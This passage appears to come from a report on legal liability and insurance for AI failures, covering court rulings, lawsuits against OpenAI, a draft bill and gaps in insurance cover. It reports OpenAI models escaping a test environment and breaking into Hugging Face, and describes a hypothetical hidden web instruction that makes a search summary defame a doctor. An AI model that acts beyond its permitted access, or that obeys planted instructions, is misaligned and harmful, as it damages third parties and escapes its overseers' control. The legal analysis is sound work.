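Companies can also be liable for AI mistakes when nobody has attacked the system. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. Google argued that users could check the answers themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both defences and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

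A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline refused to honour. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

These cases leave liability for attacks less certain. Suppose someone hides an instruction on a web page, and Google's summary then falsely calls a doctor a fraudster. If the summary is Google's own statement, the doctor could argue that it doesn't matter where the false claim came from. Google could answer that a stranger planted the instruction.

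In the United States it might also rely on Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online services from liability for information that others provide. Schneier thinks AI summaries are more like a newspaper's own articles, because the AI rewrites its sources. He also argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company could not then avoid liability for a mistake by replacing a human writer with a machine.

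### When intent decides the case

Neither negligence nor product liability requires anyone to have meant harm. Negligence depends largely on what a careful company would have foreseen and prevented, and product liability on whether the product was defective. Intent matters more in fraud claims, where the insurer would have to show that the clinic knew the image was false. It can also matter for punitive damages, which US courts award to punish a defendant, usually for conduct much worse than carelessness.

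An attacker's involvement matters most in criminal law. The main US computer crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who intentionally access a computer without permission. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, no person had wanted them to.

eNCA reported the views of several law professors on what might follow. Ryan Calo thought that a criminal case would be unlikely to succeed, because the company would have to be at least reckless. Calo explained this as being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. That is a higher bar than recklessness usually sets, which is consciously ignoring a serious risk, but even the lower bar could be hard to meet if OpenAI believed that its test environment was secure.

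Gabriel Weil observed that OpenAI would have been liable if a human employee had done the same thing. An employer generally must pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. The law does not yet treat an AI agent as an employee, so someone suing over its actions normally has to show that the company itself was at fault. This gives a developer an advantage that Schneier's approach would remove.

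Matthew Tokson described two approaches to a civil claim. Under strict liability, the developer would pay whenever its agent broke out and did damage. Under negligence, a court would ask whether the developer had been careless or whether the escape was unforeseeable. OpenAI could say that nothing like it had happened before. A claimant could answer that OpenAI had asked the models to hack and had made them less likely to refuse, so an escape was the danger the test environment was meant to contain. Calo added that foreseeability should be easier to prove in claims over later incidents, because companies now know that this can happen.

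Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company would not take legal action for the time being. But Dempsey reports in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* that 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI in August to preserve its records and said it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena that month, and California's did so in September.

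In October, eight states sued OpenAI. Their main charge is that it made unfounded claims about the safety of its products (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The complaints cite the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa's includes a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. The main charge lets the states compare what OpenAI said with how its products behaved, without first deciding whether the break-in was an attack or an accident.

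In Congress, the SAFE AI Act would deal with such events more directly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes it as a discussion draft that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That description fits the Hugging Face break-in well. It is less clear how the act would apply if a criminal used a prompt injection to make an agent attack someone. The criminal would have intended the attack but the developer would not, so liability could depend on whose intention the final text refers to.

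### Two insurance policies and a gap

Whether a loss came from an attack or an accident can affect insurance coverage even where it doesn't affect liability. Cyber policies usually pay for losses that follow unauthorised access to a network or its data, although some also cover accidental outages. In Zorz's (2026) interview *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, insurance lawyer David Halbreich says AI companies also need errors and omissions policies, which cover lapses in the services they provide, and directors and officers policies, which cover wrongful acts by their leaders.

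The missed enlarged heart seems to fall under the errors and omissions policy, but it is less clear which policy, if any, covers the altered image. The clinic had permission to submit images and never broke into anything, so a cyber insurer might say there was no unauthorised access. Many cyber policies also exclude physical injuries. If the vendor's other policies exclude losses from cyberattacks, the vendor could be liable to the patient and have no insurer willing to pay.

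Insurance cover can also depend on who the attacker is. Since 2023 the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude some losses from attacks by states. A hospital might therefore be covered if criminals shut down its X-ray service, but not if a foreign government did.

Accidents can cause a different problem because they may build up slowly. Halbreich explains that errors and omissions policies usually cover claims made while the policy is in force, and may exclude conduct before a certain date. When one company buys another, an extended policy normally covers the target's earlier conduct and a new policy covers what happens afterwards. If a claim involves both periods, it is possible that neither policy will cover it.

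Suppose another company buys the X-ray vendor in March, and the system misses enlarged hearts from January to June. If it misread a patient's scans in both February and May, each insurer might say the other should cover the patient's claim. A single altered image is less likely to cause this dispute because it has one date. Before buying cover, the vendor can ask each insurer to confirm in writing how it would treat a fault that spans the sale, and an altered image from a clinic that had permission to send it.
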